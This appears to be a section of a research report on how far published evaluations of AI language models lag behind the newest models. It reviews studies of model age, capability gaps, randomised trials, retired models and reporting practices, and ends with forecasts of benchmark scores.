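Faster peer review would also reduce model age proportionally more when researchers had tested a new model quickly. In the quarter of articles with the youngest models, the average model age would fall by 43%, from 220 to 126 days. In the oldest quarter it would fall by only 22%, from 939 to 732 days, which is still two years.

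The true gain could be somewhat larger, because faster decisions would also shorten the time papers spend at journals that reject them. Authors can already get their results to readers as early as instant publication would by posting a preprint on the day of submission, though peer reviewers won't have checked it.

Rerunning the test on the newest model just before submission could shorten the delay by five to seven months, compared with four and a half for instant peer review. Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate that developers replace model families every six to nine months, so the newest model would be three to four and a half months old on average at submission, instead of about ten. Rerunning a multiple-choice exam takes little extra work, because the questions, prompts and answer key are already in place. Essays would need another round of grading.

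## How far published evaluations trail the newest models

By 2026, the newest model tested in a typical paper was about a year and a half old at publication, and its developer had almost always released a newer one. The gap in capability is less certain because it depends on when the researchers ran their tests.

The same study can look current or outdated depending on whether the model it tested is judged by age, newer releases or capability. A July 2023 test of OpenAI's June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo used a model that was one month old, but GPT-4, which was three months older, was far more capable. Researchers who tested GPT-4 in early 2024 used a model that was almost a year old but still close to the frontier.

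### Model age in medical research

Bin Tareaf and colleagues measured how the age of the AI models named in medical research changed from January 2023 to June 2026. They searched PubMed, the field's main index, and found 11,628 records about generative language models from that period. They then used software to search the titles and abstracts for model names. About half of the records, 5,775, named a model family that the researchers could date.

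The mean lag between a model's release and the publication of a study evaluating it rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026. Some of this rise was unavoidable, because ChatGPT was so new in early 2023 that the lag could not yet be long. Also, once a developer stops updating a model family, its age grows by one quarter every quarter, whatever researchers do.

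Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated how fast the mean lag would have grown if each model family's share of papers had stayed at its 2023 level while the average lag within each family changed as it actually did. It would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter, reaching 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. The actual growth was 0.329 quarters per quarter, so the move to newer models offset 56% of the growth that would otherwise have occurred (1 − 0.329/0.753), with a 95% confidence interval of 50% to 65%.

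Suppose half of all papers test a discontinued model family and half test one that its developer keeps updating, and both start with a lag of one quarter. Three years later, the discontinued family's lag is 13 quarters and the other's is still one. If the mix of papers stays the same, the mean lag rises from 1 to 7 quarters. If only a fifth of papers still test the discontinued family, the mean rises to 3.4 quarters, so the switch offsets 60% of the increase.

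The figures depend heavily on dating each model family by its newest release. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues assumed the earliest release instead, the lag grew twice as fast, by 0.673 quarters per quarter.

Counting "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5 probably causes an error in the other direction, by overstating the lag. Bin Tareaf and colleagues grouped the two, and the 2,070 records in that group had a median lag of eight quarters, compared with one quarter for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. But many later papers that say "ChatGPT" tested a newer model. Gringras and Salahshoor identified the model from the full text of 75 such papers with stated or estimated test dates after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Only nine had used GPT-3.5, while 37 had used GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo and 29 had used GPT-4o or something newer.

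The medical papers in Kim, Landman and Sundaram's collection and the health-related publications in Gabashvili's have the same median model age, 14.2 months, and nearly the same mean, 15.7 and 16.0 months respectively. The two collections may share many papers, so the match is not fully independent confirmation.

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found a lower median of 281 days, but in a hand-picked set of only 40 records. The median was 395 days for its journal articles and 56 for its preprints. But the newest models in three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 were between 455 and 722 days old.

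### Why randomised trials looked furthest behind

Randomised trials can show whether a model helps people in practice, for example by assigning some doctors to work with it and others without it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found only 84 such trials, and could determine the models' release dates in 58. The median trial tested a model released seven quarters before publication, compared with one quarter for preprints. After adjusting for publication date, they found that trials used models 4.6 quarters older than those in a reference group of other empirical studies.

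The difference vanished among studies of model families that developers were still updating. The 22 trials in that group used models only 0.02 quarters older than those in the reference studies. But 62% of all trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 25% of studies comparing models and 16% of preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials lag because of which models researchers choose, not because trials take a long time.

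That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Suppose a team started a trial of ChatGPT in spring 2023, when GPT-3.5 was still widely used, and published it in early 2025. The trial would count as a study of a discontinued family, but all of the extra lag would come from the time the trial took. Bin Tareaf and colleagues themselves estimate that a trial takes one to two years from design to publication, which could account for most of the seven quarters.

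Dating each model family by its newest release could also hide long lags in some of these 22 trials, 11 of which named GPT-4. The group is small, and its confidence interval runs from about six weeks newer to about six weeks older than the reference studies.

Even the overall difference of 4.6 quarters depends on comparing medians. In an analysis based on means, the difference fell to 1.6 quarters and was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

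The remedy for the lag depends on its cause. If researchers choose old models, they could start with newer ones. If the trials take too long, starting with a newer model would help less, and researchers would need to be able to replace the model during the trial. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials to allow this.

### How many newer releases

The simplest measure of lag in releases is whether a newer release existed when a paper came out. One did for 94% of the papers in Kim, Landman and Sundaram's analysis and, by a stricter definition, for 97% of the 2026 publications in Gabashvili's. This measure counts a paper one release behind the same as one five releases behind, and both shares are already so close to 100% that they would barely change if research fell much further behind.

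Bin Tareaf and colleagues also divided the models into six generations and counted how many separated each paper's newest model from the frontier at publication. Randomised trials were 2.81 generations behind on average, and preprints were 1.73 behind.

Gabashvili's papers show a similar lag. The median model age in 2026 was 531 days, or about 17 months. If developers replace a model every six to nine months, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues estimate, the typical paper is roughly two to three releases behind.

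Counting releases gives each one equal weight, but they differ greatly in importance. On MedQA, o1-preview made about three quarters fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, while several later releases made almost no difference to the score.

### The gap in capability

Gringras and Salahshoor therefore measured capability directly, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale. A statistical model estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, which lets researchers compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores are meaningful. In four cases that Gringras and Salahshoor examined, a new generation scored 10 to 16 points higher than the one before, with an average gain of about 12.

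Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, an open index of research in all fields, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026. A language model read the titles and abstracts and selected 18,574 papers that tested named models on tasks in medicine, law, coding, education, science or other areas. For 12,668 of these papers, they could calculate the gap between the best model in the paper and the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

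The median gap was 10.45 points, and the middle half of the papers ranged from 1.12 to 16.72. Only 17% included a model at the frontier and so had a gap of zero. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, so the median gap equals roughly ten months of progress.

How much a gap on the index changes an exam score depends on the exam and on how close the models are to the maximum score. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 are 12.63 points apart on the index, slightly more than the median gap, and on MedQA GPT-3.5 scored 51% and GPT-4 79%. Two newer models the same distance apart on the index might differ by only a point or two on the exam, because both would already score close to the maximum.

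The gap grew by an average of 4.07 points a year, but not steadily:

| Year of publication | Median gap, ECI points | Most common best model in a paper |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12.63 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| 2024 | 2.21 | GPT-4 |
| 2025 to April 2026 | 14.01 | GPT-4o, closely followed by GPT-4 |

In 2023, the typical paper tested GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was already available. By 2024, researchers had largely moved to GPT-4, and the best available models had not improved much in the meantime. After reasoning models such as o1 arrived, most researchers stayed with GPT-4 or GPT-4o. The smaller gap in 2024 fits the MedQA record, on which scores rose slowly for a year and a half between the jumps with GPT-4 and o1-preview.

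A forecaster should therefore not expect the gap to grow by four points every year. It can shrink when progress in the newest models stalls and researchers catch up, and grow quickly after a breakthrough. Among papers from 2025 and 2026, the gap was still growing by about three points a year.

The median gap also varied by field, from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education. These figures use the best model in each paper, so results for any other models a paper tested may be much further behind.

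### How the result depends on test dates

Where a paper gave no test date, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. If that date fell before the model's release, they used the release date instead. They then repeated the analysis with other assumptions:

| Assumed time from testing to publication | Median gap, ECI points | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
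| 0 days | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

An earlier test date makes the gap smaller because frontier models scored lower then. The gap is 11 points smaller in the bottom row than in the top row, which is close to a year's progress for frontier models.

The 14.84 figure is the most useful for readers. It assumes no delay, which is almost the same as measuring the gap on the day of publication, so it requires no guess about the test date. It reflects both the choice of an older model and the time the paper took to appear.

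The figure of 3.83 almost certainly underestimates the gap at testing. For 5,359 papers, more than two fifths of the total, a test date one year before publication would fall before the model's release. Gringras and Salahshoor set the test date for those papers to the release date, when a model's gap to the frontier is smallest.

But the median gap is similarly low, at 3.52 points, among the 746 papers that state a test date and include a model with an ECI score. Their test dates don't have to be assumed, so these papers are the best direct evidence of how far behind researchers are when they run their tests.

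The 746 papers that report a date over-represent medical papers and papers that mainly test OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models. The full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor could search also come disproportionately from 2023 and 2024, and the gap in 2024 was unusually small. Researchers careful enough to report a date may also be more careful to test a recent model. Separating these effects from the effect of the dates would require calculating the gap for the same papers with the 180-day assumption.

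The 180-day assumption also distorts the comparison between journal articles, which had a median gap of 12.63 points, and preprints, which had a median gap of 2.91. Preprints skip peer review, so 180 days is probably too long for many of them, which would make their gap look too small.

### Papers that say only "ChatGPT"

In 1,897 of the 12,668 papers, the best model was identified only as "ChatGPT". Gringras and Salahshoor treated it as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which makes papers from 2025 and 2026 look especially outdated. Of the 995 papers from those years that appeared to have tested nothing newer than GPT-3.5, only 207 named GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and most of the others used only the name "ChatGPT".

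Other ways of handling the name change the median considerably:

| Treatment of "ChatGPT" with no version | Median gap, ECI points |
|---|---|
| Always GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.45 |
| Depends on the test date, with GPT-4o from May 2024 | 9.01 |
| Leave out every paper that uses the name | 7.49 |
| Best model offered in ChatGPT at the time, including paid versions | 2.21 |

The last treatment is too generous, because 46 of the 75 papers whose full text revealed the model had used one older than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was already available. The median can still move this far because the gaps cluster at a few values. A sixth of the papers have a gap of zero and a tenth have one of exactly 12.63, so reclassifying some papers can move the median from one cluster to another.

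Gringras and Salahshoor also replaced "ChatGPT" with the specific model wherever a paper's full text named one, and the median stayed at 10.45. This is only weak reassurance because they could do this for just 189 papers.

The median gap was positive and growing under every assumption about test dates, on the ECI and on two other scales, but its size is much less certain. One of the other scales, Chatbot Arena, ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers instead of by benchmark scores.

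### Cheaper versions of the same model

Developers often sell a cheaper, less capable version alongside their best model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. Even a recent study of the cheaper version may provide little evidence about the frontier. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus on the same day, but Opus scores higher on the ECI.

To measure this gap between product tiers, Gringras and Salahshoor looked for papers whose main model had a more capable counterpart in the same family. The counterpart had to have a higher ECI score, be available at the time of the test, and have been released within 90 days of the tested model. They found 4,014 such papers, with a median gap of 12.63 points.

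This result can't show that researchers tend to choose weaker versions. The comparison includes a paper only if a better version of the model it tested exists, so every gap must be positive. It excludes papers that tested the top version instead of counting their gap as zero.

The size of the gap depends largely on one pair of models. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers, the comparison is between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are better described as two generations than as two tiers. They qualify because the dataset puts their release dates exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's release date for GPT-4 makes it 91 days, and using that date lowers the median gap to 8.54 points. On a third scale, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the median gap is zero.

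### Is the lag still growing?

Bin Tareaf and colleagues and Gringras and Salahshoor found a growing lag, while Gabashvili's median model age has been roughly level since 2025.

| Study | Papers analysed | Measure | Latest result | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | 5,775, medicine | mean age of the newest model family at publication | 18 months, spring 2026 | growing by about 4 months a year |
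| Kim, Landman and Sundaram | 5,343, medicine | median age of the newest model at publication | 14.2 months, all papers | – |
| Gabashvili | 1,845, mostly health | median age of the newest model at publication | 17 months, 2026 | level since 2025 |
| Gringras and Salahshoor | 12,668, all fields | median ECI gap at testing | 14 points, 2025 to April 2026 | average gap growing by about 4 points a year |

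Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between means and medians. Both growth rates in the table describe means, which rise when the most outdated papers fall further behind, even if the typical paper doesn't. In Gabashvili's data, the median age fell by 26 days between 2025 and 2026, but the age that a quarter of the papers exceeded rose from 819 to 1,048 days. The share of papers whose newest model was at least a year old rose only slightly, from 66% to 69%.

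The typical paper now trails new releases by a roughly constant amount of time, while a large minority still tests models from 2023 and early 2024. The growth of that minority in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' data may be partly an artefact, because they count every unspecified "ChatGPT" as GPT-3.5. Gabashvili instead left out papers that didn't identify the model well enough to date it.

The studies also cover different kinds of papers. Gabashvili included only evaluations, whereas Bin Tareaf and colleagues included reviews and commentaries. The models in the reviews they included were about 3.5 quarters older than those in the reference studies, which raises the overall mean lag. Both growth rates come from straight lines fitted to several years of papers, which can keep rising even if the lag levelled off in the last year.

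The growth rates of the lag and the capability gap both imply that the models in published papers advance at about two thirds of the speed of the frontier. If the mean lag grows by 0.33 quarters per quarter, the release date of the models in papers moves forward by about eight months a year. The frontier rose by 12.5 points a year and the gap by 4.07, so the models in papers improved by about 8.4 points a year. The close match is partly luck, because other reasonable assumptions about release and test dates give anything from a third to 85% of the frontier's speed.

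The capability gap could change even if the median age stayed the same. If the frontier advanced 12.5 points a year, a model that was at the frontier when it came out would be about 18 points behind after 531 days. At twice that rate, it would be about 36 points behind.

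## Which published results mislead and which stay informative

In June 2026, Nature Medicine published a paper comparing the accuracy of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and two medical reference tools. The researchers ran their latest tests that February. In *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, the physician Vinay Prasad (2026) called the paper "already obsolete" and its result "useless by the time it appears".

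Four months is quick for a medical journal, so if Prasad is right, hardly any published exam result is worth reading. The argument rests on three premises:

1. By the time the result appears, a newer model has replaced the tested one.
2. The newer model would score materially differently.
3. Readers take the result as a statement about what AI can do today.

A four-month delay supports only the first premise. Whether the other two are true depends on the exam, the score and the paper's wording. If either is false, an old result is still useful.

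### Has a newer model replaced the tested one?

By the time a study is published, a successor to the model it tested is almost always out. Gabashvili found this was true of 97% of the 2026 publications. In a smaller audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Carlo Iacono found at least one superseded model family in 35 of 40 papers.

Readers can't always tell from a paper how old its models are. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on the Taiwan Neurology Board Examinations (2018–2024)* describes GPT-4o as OpenAI's "latest flagship" model. That was reasonable when the tests ran in February and March 2025, but the paper came out in March 2026, seven months after GPT-5. The paper also dates o1 to late 2023, about a year too early. *Comparative Performance of Large Language Models on European Gastroenterology Board-Style Questions* puts GPT-4o's release in May 2023 instead of May 2024,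 and o1's in September 2023 instead of September 2024.

A replaced model may still be in use, though. GPT-4o still had no retirement date in 2026, well after GPT-5's release, when Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues compiled such dates for *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*. A 2024 test of GPT-4o is still informative for a hospital that has built a tool on that model.

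### Would the newer model score differently?

If a published study found that models failed an exam, testing a newer model would often change the result. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* compared several generations of models with neurology residents, who are doctors training in the specialty, on the same 107 questions.

| | Score | Correct answers | Log-odds gained over the previous model |
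|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 53.3% | 57 | – |
| Neurology residents | 64.9% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 68.2% | 73 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 87 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 84.1% | 90 | 0.20 |

A paper that tested only GPT-3.5 would have reported that residents outscored the model, and the next model would have reversed that finding. Results from GPT-4o alone would still be a good guide to GPT-5, which got just three more questions right. Google's models improved even more than OpenAI's, from 39.3% with the first Gemini to 77.6% with Gemini 2.5.

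On the Toronto radiology exam, too, ChatGPT missed the pass mark by one answer, and GPT-4 had cleared it by 11 points before the paper reporting that result was published. On CFA Level III, researchers reported a failure in November 2024 and a clear pass eight months later. Scores just below a pass mark are the most likely to mislead, because a small improvement turns a fail into a pass. Scores near the top of the scale may barely change with a new model. On MedQA, the best score rose by less than a point in the two years after o1-preview.

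Rankings of the leading models can go out of date for a different reason. The models' scores are often so close that any new release can change the order. Prasad's complaint is therefore fair as a complaint about which product came first.

Larger changes are common on tests that models haven't mastered. According to OpenAI's own figures, which Iacono collected, the score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.2% with GPT-4o to 74.9% with GPT-5. Even the smaller step from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 added between 5.8 and 15.1 points on four newer tests. OpenAI's set-ups differed between some of these tests, so the new models may not account for all of the gains.

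A study of breast ultrasound reports provides the best evidence against assuming that newer models are better. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 44 models on 1,173 reports from three Chinese hospitals. The seven tasks included finding errors, grading cancer risk and recommending follow-up. They combined the results into one score between 0 and 1 and compared the 24 models with downloadable weights by release date.

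| Release period | Models | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 – July 2025 | 4 | 0.448 |
| August – September 2025 | 4 | 0.446 |
| November – December 2025 | 6 | 0.482 |
| February – March 2026 | 4 | 0.549 |
| April 2026 | 6 | 0.587 |

The average rose by 0.14 in about a year, but Cheng and colleagues warn that a recent release date is not a reliable sign of clinical performance. The best model in the oldest group scored 0.532, compared with 0.507 for the best in the next group. Among the commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.644, ahead of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.643 and GPT-5.5 at 0.615. Those differences are much smaller than the margin of error.

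This warning matters most to a hospital choosing between developers. Whether an old result still holds depends more on how a model compares with its own successors. In the Chinese GLM series, one of several series of successive models in the study, GLM-4.6 scored 0.507, GLM-5 0.618 and GLM-5.1 0.620. A result for GLM-4.6 would have been badly out of date once GLM-5 was available, but a result for GLM-5 would have stayed almost current after GLM-5.1. A new release is a reason to check an old result, but it doesn't show that the result is wrong.

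### Do readers take the result as a claim about AI today?

Authors often encourage readers to generalize beyond the models tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) draw conclusions about AI or language models as a class. They give the invented example of a study that tests GPT-4o mini with reasoning and tools off, then concludes in its abstract that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". The odds of such wording rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

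A language model labelled 18,565 abstracts for this estimate, and the two researchers corrected for its errors using 231 abstracts that they had also coded by hand. The correction raised the share from a little over 40% to near the 53.2% they counted directly in the hand-coded sample.

Even readers who check the full paper often can't tell what its result applies to. Most full texts don't say when the model was tested, and among papers on models that can reason, only 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts say whether reasoning was on. Turning reasoning on raised Kimi K2.5's MedQA score by almost ten points. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) reported every setting that applied to their model.

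The audit measured what authors wrote, which is only indirect evidence of what readers believed. For example, a doctor who sees "large language models" in an abstract may still check which models the study tested.

Gringras and Salahshoor also counted papers with several problems at once. In 8.9% of the papers for which they would expect a comparison with people, three things were true:

- The best model was at least 12 ECI points behind the frontier, about one generation.
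- The researchers had used a minimal set-up or left out key settings.
- The abstract drew a conclusion about AI in general, and the study had no human comparison.

The share was 36.8% when papers had to meet only one of the last condition's two parts. These papers are the most likely to mislead, but the audit couldn't show how many of their conclusions would change with a newer model.

### Why failures expire sooner than passes

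GPT-4's pass on the bar exam remains a fact whatever OpenAI releases next. It also sets a lower bound, because the best AI available today should be able to do at least as well. A single pass is enough to refute the claim that "language models cannot pass the bar exam", because that claim covers every model and every way of setting one up, including those that don't exist yet.

A failing score may not show what the tested model can do. In Eulerich and colleagues' accounting tests, GPT-4 passed only five of twelve exam sections with a plain prompt but all twelve with more help. A paper that reported only the plain-prompt results could have misled readers even on the day GPT-4 was released.

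The lower bound holds only if the pass was genuine, and leaked questions or a lenient grader can produce a false pass. It also applies only to the best AI available, so someone using a cheap or poorly configured model can't rely on it.

Some failures last longer than others. On the ultrasound reports, doctors correctly graded the cancer risk from a single type of scan in 86% of cases, while the best of the 44 models was correct in 59%. The comparison isn't exact, because the doctors saw only 30 of the 180 cases. But a 27-point gap between doctors and the best of 44 models released over 16 months is much harder to close than one model's failure by a single question.

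Gringras and Salahshoor examined 12,660 papers and found no evidence that those with negative conclusions tested older models, as might be expected because weaker models fail more often. After adjusting for field, year and journal, they found that models in negative papers were 0.29 ECI points closer to the frontier than those in positive papers, with a confidence interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 points further away. Even the ends of that range are small compared with the typical gap of about ten points.

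This null result is evidence against the suspicion that researchers who report failures tend to pick weaker models. Their conclusions still go out of date sooner than positive results from equally old models, because a positive result remains a lower bound on what newer models can do.

### The Oxford study of health advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that is hard to classify as stale or current. The researchers gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten written medical scenarios each. Participants had to say what kind of care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. Each of three groups could chat with one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the web). A control group used whatever they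 would normally use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website.

Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models and searched the conversations for conditions the models had mentioned to participants.

| At least one relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
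|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used the models. The models alone identified the right level of care 56.3% of the time on average. Participants who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

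In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, participants began by giving the model only part of the relevant information. Participants were also barely better than chance at picking the right suggestions from the models' replies. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and 38.7% of the conditions that participants then listed were correct.

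The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The tests ran from 21 August to 14 October 2024, and the paper appeared nearly 16 months later, on 9 February 2026. By then, GPT-4o was about 21 months old. The University of Oxford's press release, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), presented the finding as a risk of large language models in general. News headlines went further, such as The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026).

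Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* reports that Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, objected that the participants had used only three models. OpenAI had since moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. A medical blog post, gutsandgrowth's *Health Advice From A.I. Chatbots Is Frequently Wrong, Study Shows* (2026), also calls the tested version of ChatGPT "quite outdated" and quotes OpenAI's statement that current models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

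Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, told Science News in *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it." The results support this for naming conditions. Given the full scenario, the models already named relevant conditions in about 95% of cases, so a successor with more medical knowledge could add at most about five percentage points. The models alone chose the right level of care only 56% of the time, so better models could help there.

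But Mahdi's reply doesn't fully answer Roose, because a newer model may also be better at conversation. It could ask about symptoms that people leave out, and it could give one clear recommendation so that they have less to choose between. OpenAI's figure shows that its models ask follow-up questions more often, but not that people end up with better answers. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound and say it is unclear whether gains on medical benchmarks would carry over to real users.

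The percentages and the comparison with search engines are therefore dated results about three models from 2024. The study's more lasting finding is that a model can name a relevant condition 95% of the time by itself, while the people using it do so about a third of the time. This refutes the claim that a high score guarantees good advice, however well newer models perform. A new trial is needed to find out whether today's models still have the same gap.

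### Model age and claim currency

Some claims in the Oxford paper go out of date faster than others. Iacono distinguishes model age, which is the same for everything in a paper, from claim currency, which is how far the evidence still supports a particular conclusion after models, tools and products have changed. By this reasoning, a 500-day-old study can still be the best evidence on its subject, while a 20-day-old test can already mislead if its conclusion is about "AI" in general.

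Iacono sorts claims into four types, shown here with examples from the studies above:

| Type of claim | Example | How quickly it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Models fail CFA Level III | Fast, after a major new release |
| Behaviour of a product | How often ChatGPT asks a follow-up question | Fast, whenever the product changes |
| Error patterns and their causes | GPT-4 loses marks through miscalculation | Varies; a pattern can outlast a score |
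| Effects on people and institutions | People fail to pick out a chatbot's correct suggestions | Often slowly, but it still depends on the model |

A statement that only reports a model's score on a particular test at a particular time stays true. For example, GPT-4o scored 46.2% on one set of CFA essays in 2024.

The categories help most with mixed results. Callanan and colleagues found that GPT-4 barely passed CFA Level II, a capability claim that became outdated with the next generations of models. Their analysis of GPT-4's calculation errors stayed useful longer, until reasoning models largely stopped making such errors.

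Iacono presents the scheme as a proposal and gives no expiry dates. The 40 papers are a hand-picked sample that one person coded, so they can't show how common each problem is. Still, few did much to help readers judge whether a claim was current. Only seven identified the exact model version, and only three had clearly rerun part of the evaluation on a successor. A fourth added a newer model late in the work but didn't present it as an update.

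### Retired models

Researchers can no longer repeat some tests because the developer has retired the model. Wolfrath and colleagues counted 8,931 cases in which a biomedical abstract named one of the 50 most used models. In 42% of those cases, the developer had retired the model by publication or planned to do so within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days.

In 256 cases, or 2.9%, the model had already been retired when the paper appeared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024 and retired in October 2025, accounts for 57 of these, a third of the 172 papers that named it. GPT-4 was the most studied model, with 2,480 mentions, and OpenAI had scheduled its retirement for 23 October 2026.

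These figures probably understate the problem. Wolfrath and colleagues left out papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", whose results nobody could reproduce exactly. Developers can also change a model without changing its name. Only 12% of the mentions were of models with downloadable weights, which researchers can archive.

Retiring a model does little harm to claims about what AI can do now, because testing a current model is a better way to check them, but it makes progress harder to measure. The cleanest way to measure a gain is to run the old and new models on the same questions with the same prompts, as Patel and colleagues did with GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the CFA exams. Without the old model, researchers have to rely on its published scores, and differences in test set-up can change those by as much as a new generation of models would. If two studies of a retired model disagree, researchers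 can no longer test it to find out which was right.

### Reporting and retesting

If academics gave up testing AI models because their research is slow, most of the testing would be left to the companies that sell the models. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that the only checks on AI development are already inside those companies. Several smaller changes would make slow research less misleading.

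Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its three core items are the exact model version, the kind of capability the paper makes claims about and, where relevant, whether reasoning was turned on. They estimate that reporting these would take about two sentences in most papers. Existing medical checklists cover clinical trials, prediction models and diagnostic tests, but not the common studies that give an ordinary chatbot an exam. The test date is not a core item, although readers need it to work out how far behind the frontier a study was. Journals could add the core items to their submission forms.

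Dated wording takes even less effort. Iacono recommends reporting what a specific snapshot scored, on what date and with what set-up, instead of what "LLMs" achieve. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models*, published in October 2026, comes close to this standard. It lists each model's exact identifier, its release or update date and the test date of 15 August, but the researchers couldn't verify the exact build behind any of the names. One of the five, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was two days old when tested.

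To interpret a result, readers need to know the exact model version as well as the test date. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026), a study of chatbots in dementia care, says it should be read as a "historical report" of tests from April 2026. But the identifier it gives for GPT-5 comes from a later configuration file and may not match the model the researchers ran. It lists another model as "mistral-large-latest", a label that points to different models over time.

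Iacono also suggests adding a short note when a journal accepts a paper, listing newer models and the conclusions they might affect. *Gender-Attributed Persona Prompts and the Diagnostic Accuracy*, a study of two tropical diseases, does something similar. It reports tests from July and August 2024, appeared in May 2026, and names GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as later models on which to repeat the work. Readers can learn from this that GPT-4o is no longer current, but not whether the findings are likely to change.

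Testing newer models before publication helps keep a paper's results informative. *Evaluating large language models for lay summaries of radiology reports* began with five models in November 2024. The researchers added Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 and another reasoning model in February 2026, and the paper appeared in September 2026. Without the additions, its newest results would have been 22 months old at publication.

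Multiple-choice exams are cheap enough to rerun in full. Where a full rerun is too expensive, Iacono suggests choosing a small set of cases in advance and running them on a successor. If researchers retest only the questions that the old model got wrong, the score can only go up, so they also need some that it got right. With 30 questions and a true score of 80%, the margin of error is about 14 points either way. A sample that size can detect a jump like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o in neurology, but not the step from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

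Trials with people are harder to update, and simulating the participants doesn't solve that problem yet. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did. Their results for each scenario also showed no relationship to the real participants' results.

A retest with real people may be affordable. The Oxford team collected its data in under eight weeks and paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total, though staff and platform costs would add to that. The 16 months between the end of testing and publication left enough time to test a newer model with one more group of participants and a fresh control group.

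## How forecasts of test scores have turned out

To forecast a test score, a forecaster needs a starting point and an expected rate of improvement. The starting point can be too low because research is slow to appear, and the best model may already do better than the latest study suggests. A forecaster with current scores can still expect too little progress, or too much. Once the result is in, readers can't tell which mistake a forecaster made without a record of what the forecaster had seen.

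Few people have made precise forecasts about licensing exams. Bommarito and Katz came closest to making one with their 18-month estimate for the bar exam. GPT-4 passed in less than three months, but Chicago-Kent College of Law describes the prediction only as "quite possible", so it can't count as a miss. Most forecasts with a clear question, deadline and outcome concern general benchmarks.

### Steinhardt's contest

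In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from high-school level to professional fields such as law and medicine, and MATH, a set of competition problems without answer options.

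| Benchmark | Best score, August 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | – | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Image recognition under attack | – | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. They had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025.

The size of the error in the MATH forecast depended a lot on luck. Google published the top score, from a model called Minerva, on the day of the deadline. The best score until then was about 7%, so if Google had waited a day, the forecast would have been almost six points too high instead of 38 points too low.

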